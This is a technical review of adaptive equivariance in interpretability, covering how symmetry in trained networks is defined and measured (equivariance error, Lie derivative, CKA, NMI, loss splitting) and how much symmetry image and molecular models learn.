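# Adaptive Equivariance in Interpretability: Fitting Analysis Tools to the Symmetry a Model Has Learned

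## What does it mean for an analysis tool to respect a symmetry?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. Adaptive equivariance is an interpretability approach for networks whose inputs come in several equivalent versions, such as a microscope image of a cell and the same image turned on its side. Networks often respond to the turned image in a regular way, though seldom perfectly so. An analyst can build that regularity into her analysis tools, and in the adaptive approach she first estimates it from the network instead of specifying it in advance. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) gives the fullest worked example.

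An analyst runs a photograph of a mug through an image classifier and records the activation at one layer, which is the vector of numbers the layer computes for that input. She rotates the photograph by 90 degrees, records the activation again, and gets a different vector. The network may have one internal marker for mugs that changes predictably as the picture turns, or it may have a marker for upright mugs and an unrelated one for sideways mugs. Both accounts fit the two vectors equally well, and the analyst can only begin to choose between them by checking whether the same change connects the upright and rotated versions of other pictures.

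### Groups, orbits and the rule ρ(g)

The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing. Applying one member after another always gives a member of the set, and the set contains a way to undo each member. This group of rotations is called C4, and adding mirror flips gives D4, which has eight members. The orbit of an image is the set of versions the group produces. Most photographs have four versions under C4, but a plain rectangle has only two because a half turn leaves it unchanged.

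An analyst often needs one member of the orbit, such as the upright one, to represent the rest. This member is called the canonical input. The choice may reflect something real about the subject, or it may be a convention. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) gives the orientation of crystal lattices in materials datasets as an example of a convention.

Write ψ(x) for the activation that input x produces and gx for the input after transformation g. The activation is invariant if ψ(gx) = ψ(x) for every g and x. It is equivariant if

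ψ(gx) = ρ(g)ψ(x),

where ρ(g), the feature-space action, is a rule that depends on the transformation and not on the image. Usually ρ(g) is a matrix. Invariance is the special case in which the matrix changes nothing. The matrices also have to compose as the transformations do, so the matrix for a quarter turn, applied four times, must bring every activation back to where it started.

The most important part of this definition is that one rule must work for all images. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, pointed out that some rule exists whenever the activation preserves all the information in the image, because one can reconstruct the image, turn it, and run it through the network again. Nearly any representation has such a rule, so finding one explains nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore asked for a simple map,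 such as a linear one, that works for any image.

Erdogan and Lucic make the same choice because many transformations of interest, including rotations, are themselves linear. But the layers of a network are nonlinear, so a linear change in the input need not produce a linear change in the activation. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives the counterexample of a layer that outputs the squares of mixtures of its inputs. These squares contain products of different entries, so in general no matrix maps the outputs before the transformation to those after it, even where each set of outputs fully determines the other. Squared quantities are common in real networks, so whether a matrix can describe the change should be checked layer by layer.

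### Four units that track orientation

Suppose a layer has four units that respond to edges facing up, right, down and left, in that order. For an upright image, the activation is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1). Each clockwise quarter turn of the image moves every response to the next unit, with the last unit's response moving to the first.

| Turn of the image | Up | Right | Down | Left | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
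| 0° | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 90° | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 270° | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Here ρ(90°) is the matrix that shifts the entries by one place. The four-number vector is equivariant and the sum is invariant. The sum, 1.1, still shows that there is an edge but no longer shows which way it faces.

Suppose instead that the image turned by 90 degrees produces (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0), where the shift rule predicts (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0). The equivariance error, here the squared distance between the actual and predicted activations, is 0.2² = 0.04. This is about 5 per cent of the predicted vector's squared length, 0.83. The sum of the activations also drops from 1.1 to 0.9. The layer's symmetry is still recognisable, but only approximate.

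The measured error depends on which rule the analyst tests. An analyst who expected invariance would compare the first two rows of the table directly and find a squared distance of 1.30, even though the layer is perfectly equivariant. Schlesinger and colleagues show the same problem with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector in image processing. Rotating the image by 180 degrees flips the sign of the filter's output, so testing whether the output simply rotates with the image gives a large error, even though the filter is equivariant. Nobody has specified the right rule for the hidden layers of a trained network, so this mistake is always possible there.

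A different fixed rule can also account for what looks like an irregularity. Suppose the second unit gives 7/9 of the response it should for every image. The pure shift no longer describes the layer exactly, but a modified shift does. It multiplies the value moving into the second place by 7/9 and the value moving out by 9/7, and four applications still return every vector to its start. If the shortfall varies from image to image, no single matrix can reproduce it unless the shortfall depends linearly on the rest of the activation.

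Real networks contain families much like these four units. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that come in ten rotated copies. Rotating the image changes which copy responds, so the rotation amounts to reordering the units. Later units combine the curve detectors into circle detectors, which respond at any orientation, much like the sum in the table. Some families are missing a rotated copy, so the match with the textbook definition is loose in places.

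### Symmetry of the data, of the network and of the tool

People use the word "symmetry" for facts about three different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them without notice.

Some symmetry claims concern the data or the task, which Lawrence and colleagues distinguish. A distribution of images is symmetric if an image x and its rotated version gx are equally likely, p(x) = p(gx). A task is symmetric if transforming the input transforms the right answer correspondingly, f(gx) = gf(x), which for a classifier means that the label doesn't change. Baseballs appear in photographs at every angle, while coffee mugs mostly appear with the handle at the side. An upside-down mug is still a mug, so the task can be symmetric even when the distribution is not.

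They test the distribution by training a classifier to tell original examples from randomly rotated ones. If the data are symmetric, the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 50 per cent. If every image is upright and the group is C4, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 per cent, because one random rotation in four leaves the image unchanged. Using the test with 3D rotations, they found that orientations in both QM9 (small molecules) and ModelNet40 (everyday objects) are far from uniform, although a molecule has no natural way up. The assumption that rotated versions are equally common in a scientific dataset is therefore probably worth checking.

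A network's symmetry is a property of its trained weights. It may come from the architecture or from training, though Schlesinger and colleagues stress that training on rotated copies does not guarantee it. It can also exceed what the task allows. For example, a network that must give the same answer for every rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this incorrect equivariance, because the constraint contradicts the right answer on inputs that occur. It calls the equivariance extrinsic when the constraint only concerns inputs that never occur, and finds that this may even help learning. So neither the data nor the task determines what symmetry a given network has.

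An analysis tool can also respect a symmetry. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) consider a heart trace shifted in time. If the shift does not change the network's diagnosis, a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that mattered, should shift with the trace, and a list of the most influential training examples should stay the same. Existing tools do not always behave this way. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a classifier that assigns "T-shirt" exactly the same probability before and after an image is transformed, while a widely used saliency method produces clearly different maps for the two versions.

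From this they argue that a faithful explanation must share the symmetry of the model it explains. The argument is sound for the models they consider, which are exactly invariant. It also implies that an explanation should not have a symmetry the model lacks, because an explanation that must be the same for both versions will hide any difference in how the network treats them. A tool therefore respects a symmetry in a useful sense only if its symmetry matches the network's, and the symmetry of the data is at best a hint about what that is.

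### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

To ask whether the mug photographs contain one feature or two, one needs an account of what a feature is. Most current work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, for which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is the usual reference. On this view a feature is a direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum of a few such directions:

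ψ(x) = z₁(x)D₁ + z₂(x)D₂ + … + z_C(x)D_C.

Each D is the direction of one feature, and each z is its strength in the input x. Recent statements of the hypothesis, such as the one in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), require the strengths to be zero or positive, with only a few above zero for any input. Because so few features are active at once, a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, causes some interference between the features.

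Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, since language models represent days of the week and months of the year in circles. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that such claims should name the model, layer, feature and dataset. The circular cases resemble orbits because in both, several versions of one thing follow each other in a cycle, which a plain list of directions cannot record.

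A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find feature directions in recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation a into a code z, whose entries are called latents. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and sums the results to give a reconstruction â. These directions form the dictionary. Both the encoder and decoder are trained to make the reconstruction loss ‖a − â‖² small. The code normally has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so without another constraint the SAE could reproduce its input in uninformative ways. To prevent this, some versions penalize the total size of the latents, and others use TopK, which keeps the K largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

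In the four-unit layer, the vectors for the upright image and the quarter turn, (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.22. With K = 1, an SAE can use only one direction at a time, so it needs four directions to reconstruct the four rows of the table, ignoring the constant offset that most SAEs include. Nothing in the loss connects those directions to each other. The analyst therefore gets a count of four features, because the tool counts each direction as a separate feature.

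Erdogan and Lucic rewrite the hypothesis so that the count can come out differently. In their version the strengths stay fixed when the input turns, and the directions move:

ψ(gx) = z₁(x)ρ(g)D₁ + … + z_C(x)ρ(g)D_C.

The direction (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) and the shift rule now describe the whole table. Without the rule, a dictionary may need up to four latents per feature for C4 and eight for D4, one for each member of the group. The same matrix ρ(g) applies to every feature in the dictionary, so the analyst has to find it only once.

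To find out what information a set of activations or latents contains, researchers train a probe on it, which is a simple classifier that predicts a known property of the input. In one experiment, Erdogan and Lucic use images of simple shapes and ask, among other things, whether a given shape is present and whether it is present in a given orientation. Rotating the image can change the answer to the second question but not the first. In the four-unit layer, a probe on the sum could detect an edge, but a probe would need the full vector to determine which way the edge faces. As Lee and colleagues emphasise, a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it to produce its output. Testing that requires intervening on the activation and observing what changes.

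### Ignore the symmetry, impose it or fit it

An analyst can choose from three policies. The first is to ignore the symmetry and train a plain SAE on activations from images in every orientation. This requires no assumption about the symmetry that could turn out to be false, but the analyst has to work out which dictionary entries are rotated versions of each other.

She can impose the symmetry exactly by fixing ρ(g) before looking at the activations. This is clearly right for a network with built-in equivariance, since the architecture supplies the formula. For the altered four-unit layer it is slightly wrong, because the tool gives 0.9 for the turned image where the network computes 0.7, which makes the layer look more symmetric than it is.

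Or she can fit the rule to the network by estimating ρ(g) from pairs of activations that the same image produces before and after turning. If the second unit responds weakly to every image, the estimate includes the factor of 7/9. But she still has to choose the group and assume that one matrix per transformation works for every input. If that assumption is badly wrong, the fitted matrix averages over cases that have little in common.

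Erdogan and Lucic raised this choice for interpretability researchers in a paper for a NeurIPS workshop in November 2025. Researchers had developed SAEs mostly on language models and were by then applying them to proteins, molecules and cell images, where rotations and similar transformations are common, but they had largely overlooked the symmetries. An analyst seldom knows how equivariant a network trained on such data is, so Erdogan and Lucic proposed adapting the tool to the model by training a matrix alongside the SAE to predict how the activations change when the input is rotated. They note that the tool can use an exact rule instead if the architecture supplies one. For any other network, an analyst who wants to impose an exact symmetry must first check that the network has it, and that check is itself difficult.

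## How can the symmetry a network has learned be measured?

An analyst can fit a tool to a symmetry only if she can measure it. This is fairly easy to do from a network's input and output, because she rotates the input herself and usually knows how the output should respond. A label should stay the same, for example, while the predicted force on an atom should rotate with the molecule. Measuring symmetry is harder in the hidden layers, where interpretability tools mostly work, because she doesn't know ρ(g) there and so has no prediction to compare the activations with.

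Researchers get around this by assuming a rule, estimating one from the activations, or choosing a statistic that has the same value under a class of rules. All of these methods can give wrong results, sometimes ranking an untrained network as more symmetric than one that is equivariant by construction.

### Testing an assumed rule

The simplest measure is the squared distance from the four-unit example:

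EE(g) = ‖ψ(gx) − ρ(g)ψ(x)‖².

The analyst averages the error over many images, and often divides it by the squared length of the predicted activation to compare layers whose activations differ in scale. If her rule for predicting the activation is right, an error of zero on every image means that the layer is equivariant on those images, but a wrong rule can make the error misleading.

Measuring how much a filter's output changes when its input is rotated can give a misleading picture of its equivariance, as the Sobel filter shows. Its horizontal version takes a 3×3 patch of pixels, multiplies the right column by 1, 2 and 1 and the left column by −1, −2 and −1, ignores the middle column and adds up the results. A patch with ones in the right column and zeros elsewhere gives 4. After a half turn, the ones are in the left column and the filter gives −4. After a quarter turn, they fill the top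 or bottom row and the filter gives 0. An analyst who expects the value to stay the same finds a squared error of 64 for the half turn and 16 for the quarter turn, even though the half turn only flips the sign. Equivariance fails at the quarter turn, because patches with ones on the right and ones on the left give 4 and −4 before the turn but both give 0 after it, so no rule can recover the original value.

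Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, adapted the test to transformations that come in arbitrarily small steps, such as rotation by any angle or a shift by part of a pixel. They turn the input by a small angle t, run the network, turn the output back by t and compare it with the original output. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the two drift apart:

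Lf(x) = lim (t→0) [ρ_out(t)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(t)x) − f(x)] / t.

The local equivariance error (LEE) averages its squared length over the data and divides by the number of outputs, d:

LEE(f) = E‖Lf(x)‖² / d.

Standard automatic differentiation computes the derivative, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a step size. If the derivative is zero at every input, for every basic direction of movement, the network is equivariant to every transformation that can be built from small steps. In practice, the analyst computes it only near her test images. A network could handle slight rotations of upright photographs smoothly and still fail on upside-down ones, so Gruver and colleagues treat the measure as a proxy for equivariance to large transformations.

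The Lie derivative is useful mainly because it obeys the chain rule, so the derivative of a whole network is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is that layer's own derivative multiplied by the amount that later layers amplify or dampen it. The terms can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the size of the total, but they show which layers introduce the equivariance error. Gruver and colleagues traced much of this error to aliasing. A layer aliases when it stores fine detail on a grid too coarse to hold it, and the detail reappears as a false, coarser pattern. When the image shifts, the false pattern moves by the wrong distance, or even in the wrong direction. Tests that shift images by whole pixels do not detect this.

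The rule for how each layer should transform is still an assumption. When a layer's activations form a grid, Gruver and colleagues turn the grid back. When they don't, they expect the numbers to stay the same. These rules are wrong for some networks that are perfectly equivariant. Suppose a layer has two channels, one with the output of a horizontal Sobel filter and the other with the output of a vertical one. A quarter turn of the image turns both grids, but it also swaps the channels and flips one sign. The pair is equivariant, but turning the grids alone doesn't reproduce the change. Steerable networks, which have built-in equivariance, mix their channels in this way. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated the inputs of several such networks in half-degree steps, and the local equivariance error failed to detect the equivariance of any of them.

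### Fitting the rule to pairs of activations

The analyst can instead estimate the rule. For each transformation g, Lenc and Vedaldi look for the matrix A and offset b that minimise

λR(A) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(ψ(gxᵢ), Aψ(xᵢ) + b),

where ℓ measures the mismatch between the actual and predicted activations and R penalises complicated matrices. The penalty is necessary because the matrix has about as many entries as the square of the number of activations. Lenc and Vedaldi tried this on HOG features, a hand-designed image description that counts edge directions in each small cell of an image. Even for a 5×5 array of cells the matrix had a million entries, and they had 1,000 training images. Ordinary least squares overfitted badly. The best results came from allowing only five non-zero entries in each row, or about 0.2 per cent of the matrix. For a half turn, where the true rule merely reorders the features,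 this restricted fit found it exactly and the less restricted ones did not.

A fitted map can predict activations well simply because the transformation barely changes them, as when an analyst rotates a picture by two degrees. The analyst therefore has to compare the fitted map with the identity map, which changes nothing. Lenc and Vedaldi did so by inserting fitted maps into AlexNet, an early image classifier, to undo the effect of a flipped input before the later layers finished the classification. AlexNet misclassified 43 per cent of ordinary test images. With images upside down, the error rose to 75 per cent, and a map fitted at the first convolutional layer brought it back to 43 per cent. With images mirrored left to right, the error was 44 per cent without a map and 43 per cent with one. Both fitted maps brought the error to the same level, but only the one for upside-down images improved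 much on the identity map, because AlexNet was already close to invariant under mirroring.

The same experiments give a reason not to rely on activation error alone. Lenc and Vedaldi trained some maps to reproduce the activations and others to preserve the classification. From the third convolutional layer onwards, the maps trained to reproduce the activations did so more closely but led to more misclassified images. Evidently, even a small error can affect the part of the activations that later layers use.

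The result also depends on what kind of map the analyst allows. Schlesinger and colleagues passed an equivariant filter's output through a step that appends squared mixtures, the case that no matrix can describe. Fitted linear maps left residuals near 0.7, on a scale where an affine map fitted to randomly shuffled pairs gives 1.0. The filter still ranked above a non-equivariant one, but an analyst who saw only the 0.7 would probably have concluded that the symmetry was mostly absent.

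At the restrictive end, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, consider only rules that move each channel's pattern to another channel. For each channel of the network's response to a rotated image, they search all the channels of its response to the original image for the one whose pattern, once rotated, matches best. The layer's score is the average of these best matches. This suits families like the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but not layers whose channels become mixtures of one another. The method also matches each channel separately, so several channels can share the same match, and in a wide layer the best of many candidates will match fairly well by chance.

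Bruintjes and colleagues also found that cosine similarity, which many earlier studies had used to compare activations, can be high just because the activations have a large average. The vectors (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although one rises where the other falls. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average first and gives −1. In a network trained on small photographs, cosine-based scores across layers had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for Pearson-based scores. A graph of cosine similarity by depth may therefore largely show which layers have large activations.

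Unlike pure scores, fitting produces a matrix that an analyst can put into a tool, as Erdogan and Lucic do in their adaptive SAE.

### Measuring without a rule

If a layer is equivariant, its activation on an image determines its activation on the turned image, and the reverse also holds because every ρ(g) has an inverse. Schlesinger and colleagues test for this directly. Let Y be the layer's output on a random image and Y′ its output on the turned version. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to identify Y, and the mutual information I(Y;Y′) is the number of bits that either output reveals about the other. Normalised mutual information is

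NMI(Y, Y′) = 2I(Y;Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

It equals 1 exactly when each output determines the other. A value below 1 therefore rules out equivariance under any rule, linear or nonlinear.

They tested normalized mutual information (NMI) on the Sobel filter, using all 65,536 possible 4×4 images with two pixel values and reducing each output to one sum per quadrant. For turns of 90 and 270 degrees the NMI is 0.195, because the outputs carry about 6.49 bits and share 1.27 of them. At 180 degrees it is 1.0. A half turn flips the sign of the output, which made the squared error fail, but the NMI can be computed without specifying the flip in advance. The Laplacian, a filter that treats the horizontal and vertical directions alike, scores 1.0 at every turn.

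An NMI of 1 means very little when every image has its own distinct activation. The layer then keeps all the information in the image, so Lenc and Vedaldi's objection that some rule is bound to exist applies again. Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrate this without a filter. The 16-pixel images and their turned versions share the full 16 bits. Pairing each image with a random turned image also gives 16 bits, because no value occurs twice. The coarse quadrant sums avoid this problem for the Laplacian, where random pairing gives only 0.8 of 7.3 bits. Real activations are long lists of continuous numbers that almost never repeat, so NMI is impractical to compute for them and nearly meaningless.

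For real networks Schlesinger and colleagues use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers developed to compare the layers of different networks. The analyst takes a set of images and computes the dot product of the activations for every pair. This gives a table K of how similar the layer makes each image to every other. She makes a second table K′ from the turned images, centres both tables, which amounts to subtracting the average activation from each set, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

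CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

If ρ(g) is orthogonal, it preserves lengths and angles, as rotations, reflections and reorderings of the activation space do. Dot products then stay the same, so the two tables are identical and CKA is 1. An analyst who measures a CKA below 1 can therefore rule out exact equivariance under any orthogonal rule without finding the rule. She can also see which group a network has by repeating the comparison over many angles. In networks with built-in rotations, 1 − CKA drops to zero at the angles the architecture supports and rises in between. It peaks at 0.04 for a network with sixteen built-in rotations and at 0.51 for one with none.

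The four-unit layer whose second unit always responds too weakly shows why it matters whether the matrix rule is orthogonal. Its rule is exact but stretches some entries and shrinks others, so the similarity tables differ and CKA will usually fall below 1. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that for groups such as rotations one can always choose coordinates in which the rule is orthogonal. Designers of equivariant networks can use such coordinates from the start, but a trained network has whatever coordinates training produced, and there Schlesinger and colleagues assume that the rule is close to orthogonal. They add that departures should largely cancel when one compares two networks of identical architecture. That seems reasonable for comparisons, but it doesn't help much with a single network, where a CKA of 0.9 could come from an irregular symmetry or from a perfectly regular one with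 uneven scaling.

In their controls, CKA fell to 0.038 without any loss of information when they randomly relabelled the outputs of the equivariant Laplacian, keeping different outputs different. After the step that appends squares, it was 0.74. The same step gives 0.007 for the Sobel filter at a quarter turn, so the equivariant filter still stands out clearly. CKA values are much easier to interpret alongside a control like this, or the value for shuffled pairs, than alone.

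A high CKA does not establish that the layer follows a particular rule, as Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the test set contains only upright images, and the analyst finds a CKA of 1 for both the quarter turn and the half turn. An orthogonal map, perhaps with an offset and a change of scale, then connects the activations in each comparison. But applying the quarter-turn map twice need not give the half-turn map, as it must for a genuine ρ(g). If the test set includes every orientation of every image, a CKA of exactly 1 does guarantee that the maps compose this way. However, a trained network is unlikely to score exactly 1, and a score of 0.98 does not provide the same guarantee.

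### Where the measures disagree

Schlesinger and colleagues compared several measures on networks that process point clouds, which are sets of coordinates, under rotation in a plane. One network had exact rotation equivariance built in. The other three were ordinary fully connected networks, one trained with rotated copies of the data, one trained without them, and one untrained.

The comparison includes *LieGG* (2022), which uses the network's gradients to search for small input changes that leave the output unchanged, and then checks whether rotation is among them. The other methods start with a transformation and test how the network responds. In the table, lower numbers mean more symmetry.

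| Network | Local equivariance error | LieGG | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in equivariance | 0.9999 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Trained with rotated copies | 0.3702 | 0.0576 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without rotated copies | 0.6413 | 0.0685 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.1695 | 0.4601 |

The local equivariance error ranks the untrained network first and the exactly equivariant one last, with a value of 0.9999. That value probably follows from the formula. Schlesinger and colleagues divide the length of the Lie derivative by the length of the features, whereas Gruver and colleagues divide its squared length by the number of outputs. A vector that turns with the input changes by its own length per radian. If the features are such vectors and the formula assumes that they should stay fixed, the ratio is 1.

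The untrained network scores well because it hardly responds to its input. Its gradient is more than 700 times smaller than those of the other networks, so turning the input barely changes the output. The original formula has the same weakness, because the derivative of a constant output is zero and remains zero whatever the divisor. A constant output is perfectly invariant, so the score is right in that sense, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned a symmetry. CKA avoids the problem by subtracting the average and rescaling the remaining variation.

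LieGG gets the order right here, but it searches only for changes to the input that leave the output the same. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to an output vector of 64 invariant numbers, it found the symmetry, with a score of 0.0002. For a vector of 128 numbers that rotated with the input, the score was 0.437 and LieGG found no symmetry, while 1 − CKA was zero. LieGG therefore detects invariance, but many hidden layers are equivariant without being invariant.

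Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, designed their measure to separate a layer that has lost spatial information from one that has only rearranged it. They treat every position on the activation grid as a variable, and every combination of an image and a channel as one observation of all those variables. After discarding minor variation, they use canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of positions before and after the transformation that correlate most strongly. Write cᵢ for the i-th correlation, and wᵢ and vᵢ for the weights that produce it. The two scores are

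S_equiv = (1/r) Σ cᵢ and S_inv = (1/r) Σ cᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

The equivariance score is high if the information survives in any linear arrangement, while the invariance score is high only if the same positions also carry it. To check this, Lin and colleagues shifted, scaled and rotated recorded activations. The equivariance score stayed above 0.85 and the invariance score fell sharply, as it should. Random activations scored near zero on both.

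That check only moved activations around the grid, so it could not show what happens when channels mix. SEIS matches each channel before a rotation with the same channel afterwards, but in the pair of Sobel filters, the rotation moves the matching pattern to the other channel. When Schlesinger and colleagues applied a steerable network's true transformation rule, SEIS labelled the information as destroyed, although it classified a plain rotation of the grid correctly. SEIS also needs a grid, so they could not run it on the point clouds.

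CKA did well in these comparisons, but it almost completely misses aliasing. Schlesinger and colleagues took a network with built-in equivariance, whose architecture supplies the correct ρ(g), and rotated its inputs by about 115 degrees. The relative equivariance error was 0.134, mostly because rotating a square pixel grid by that angle requires interpolation. Keeping only a subset of the positions in the activation grid, a common way to shrink it, raised the error by 62 per cent to 0.217. Blurring the grid first, the standard remedy, reduced the error to 0.153. CKA was 0.9994 originally, 0.9995 after subsampling and 0.9989 with blurring added. Aliasing changes every activation a little but barely changes the pattern of similarities between images, and CKA depends only on that pattern. An analyst who knows ρ(g) should therefore use the plain equivariance error. If she doesn't know it, even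 a CKA of 0.999 does not rule out a sizeable equivariance error. She can at least keep interpolation out of the measurement by testing quarter turns, which only rearrange pixels.

### Splitting the loss

None of these scores tells the analyst how much an imperfect symmetry matters. An error of 0.2 may be serious in one network and negligible in another. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, express it as a share of the network's total loss. For each input x they apply a random rotation T, run the network and undo the rotation on the output, which gives T⁻¹f(Tx). For an equivariant network the result is the same for every T. Let μ(x) be the average over all rotations. If the loss is the mean squared error over D outputs, it splits exactly:

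L = (1/D) E‖μ(x) − y‖² + (1/D) E‖T⁻¹f(Tx) − μ(x)‖².

The first term is the prediction error that would remain if the network always gave its average answer. The second is the equivariance error, and it is zero only for an equivariant network. No cross term appears because deviations from an average cancel out. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) had published the same split a few months earlier in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*

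Suppose the right answer is 1.0 and the network's outputs for the four quarter turns, once rotated back, are 0.8, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. Their average is 0.95, so the prediction error is 0.05² = 0.0025. Their variance, 0.0125, is the equivariance error. The two errors add up to 0.015, which matches the mean squared error computed directly from the four outputs, and the equivariance error is 83 per cent of that total.

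Now suppose that every answer is lower by 0.5. The spread is the same, but the prediction error is 0.3025 and the equivariance share drops to 4 per cent. A low percentage can therefore mean either that the network is nearly symmetric or that it is bad at its task. Shen and colleagues saw the reverse during training, when the percentage sometimes rose slowly because the prediction error kept falling after the equivariance error had levelled off. The choice of scale can also change other conclusions. For Proteína, a network that generates protein structures by gradually removing noise, the loss share is highest at time 0.9, close to the finished structure. An earlier measure, based on the variance of normalised outputs, peaked at 0.5.

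The split requires that rotated versions of the data be equally likely and that the loss not depend on orientation. For other convex losses, the equivariance term becomes the total loss minus the loss of the average answer, and this difference is never negative. The variance computed from N sampled rotations is slightly too small, so the analyst multiplies it by N/(N − 1). Five to ten rotations per molecule were enough for a stable estimate.

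The method also requires knowing how the output rotates, because it undoes that rotation, so it cannot be applied directly to a hidden layer. Equivariance at the output does not guarantee equivariance in earlier layers. Nowara and colleagues studied VoxMol, a network without built-in rotation equivariance that reconstructs and generates molecules on a three-dimensional grid. Its reconstructions rotated almost perfectly with the molecule, but its hidden activations differed considerably between orientations. The researchers took this as a sign that the network stores redundant versions of each molecule.

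Shen and colleagues rotated the hidden activations of a molecule and compared them with the activations of the rotated molecule. The median cosine similarity was 0.6, about what they found for two different molecules. When they compared the activations without rotating them, they got 0.64, against 0.58 for different molecules. They concluded that the layer is neither equivariant nor invariant. The claim that it is not invariant is well supported. The claim that it is not equivariant is weaker, because the test covers only one rule, in which the activations turn as a grid. The pair of Sobel filters is exactly equivariant but would fail both tests. The score of 0.58 for different molecules also suggests that the activations share a large average, which can make cosine similarity misleading. It is still unclear whether VoxMol stores separate versions of each molecule or one version that changes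 by an unfamiliar rule. Better ways to find out would be to measure CKA between the original and rotated activations or to compare a fitted map with the identity.

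## How much symmetry do networks learn when none is built in?

Networks without built-in symmetry usually learn much of it in training, but rarely all of it. The best evidence comes from image classifiers and from networks for molecules, materials and fluids, because researchers in those fields know which transformations to test. Nobody has a list of transformations to test for language, so the evidence there is harder to interpret.

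### Image classifiers

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to curves at different orientations, are an early example of naturally occurring equivariance, since nothing in the architecture relates one orientation to another. Olah and colleagues found similar families of units for changes in size and colour and for left-right reflection. They inspected units, so they showed that such families arise but did not measure how much of a layer belongs to them.

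In 2022 Gruver and colleagues measured learned equivariance in hundreds of trained classifiers by computing the Lie derivative. Larger and more accurate classifiers tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Some vision transformers, which cut an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it, were more equivariant than convolutional networks. In 2023 Bruintjes and colleagues found that classifiers with more learned translation equivariance also tended to be more accurate. In their experiments, convolutions, reduced capacity and data augmentation (training on randomly transformed copies of the examples) all increased learned equivariance.

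The finding about augmentation has held up best. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, on small photographs, with and without augmentation by slight random rotations, shifts and changes of size. In the deepest layers, augmentation raised the SEIS equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41. The gain in invariance therefore did not come from discarding spatial information.

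The two older studies give conflicting results on model size. Gruver and colleagues compared published models, which differ in training data and method as well as size, so size may not have caused the difference they saw. Shen and colleagues later varied size within a single training set-up and found that it barely changed how quickly molecular networks became equivariant. Size alone is probably a poor predictor of how much symmetry a network learns.

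Lin and colleagues measured equivariance layer by layer in one vision transformer, and its score rose from 0.44 to about 0.59, then fell to 0.47. The score for ResNet-101, a convolutional network, fell from 0.94 to 0.51. The transformer therefore looks much less equivariant in its early layers but about the same at the end, so a test on outputs alone would miss the early difference. The transformer's low early scores may partly come from the method. Its patches are 16 pixels wide, but at the usual image width of 224 pixels, the largest shift in the test was about 11 pixels. Rearranging whole patches cannot reproduce a shift smaller than one patch.

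### Molecules and materials

Shen and colleagues studied three networks that have to learn how their outputs rotate in three dimensions: Proteína, VoxMol and EScAIP, which predicts the force on each atom in a molecule. During training, they repeatedly measured what share of the loss on held-out molecules came from equivariance error. In all three networks, the share dropped to 2 per cent or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes.

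That figure describes a low point early in training, and the share often rose again.

| Network | Low point | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | 0.1% | Rises to 0.3%, then falls below 0.1% given enough data |
| Proteína | 2% or less | From 0.04% on pure noise to about 6% near the finished structure |
| VoxMol | About 2%, from 80% at the start | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

The drop came after a similar number of training steps regardless of dataset size. Proteína reached it 4 per cent of the way through its first pass over the full set of 225,000 proteins, and after about 53 passes over a set of about 200. Small datasets did matter later in training. When EScAIP had only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its equivariance error kept growing as training continued.

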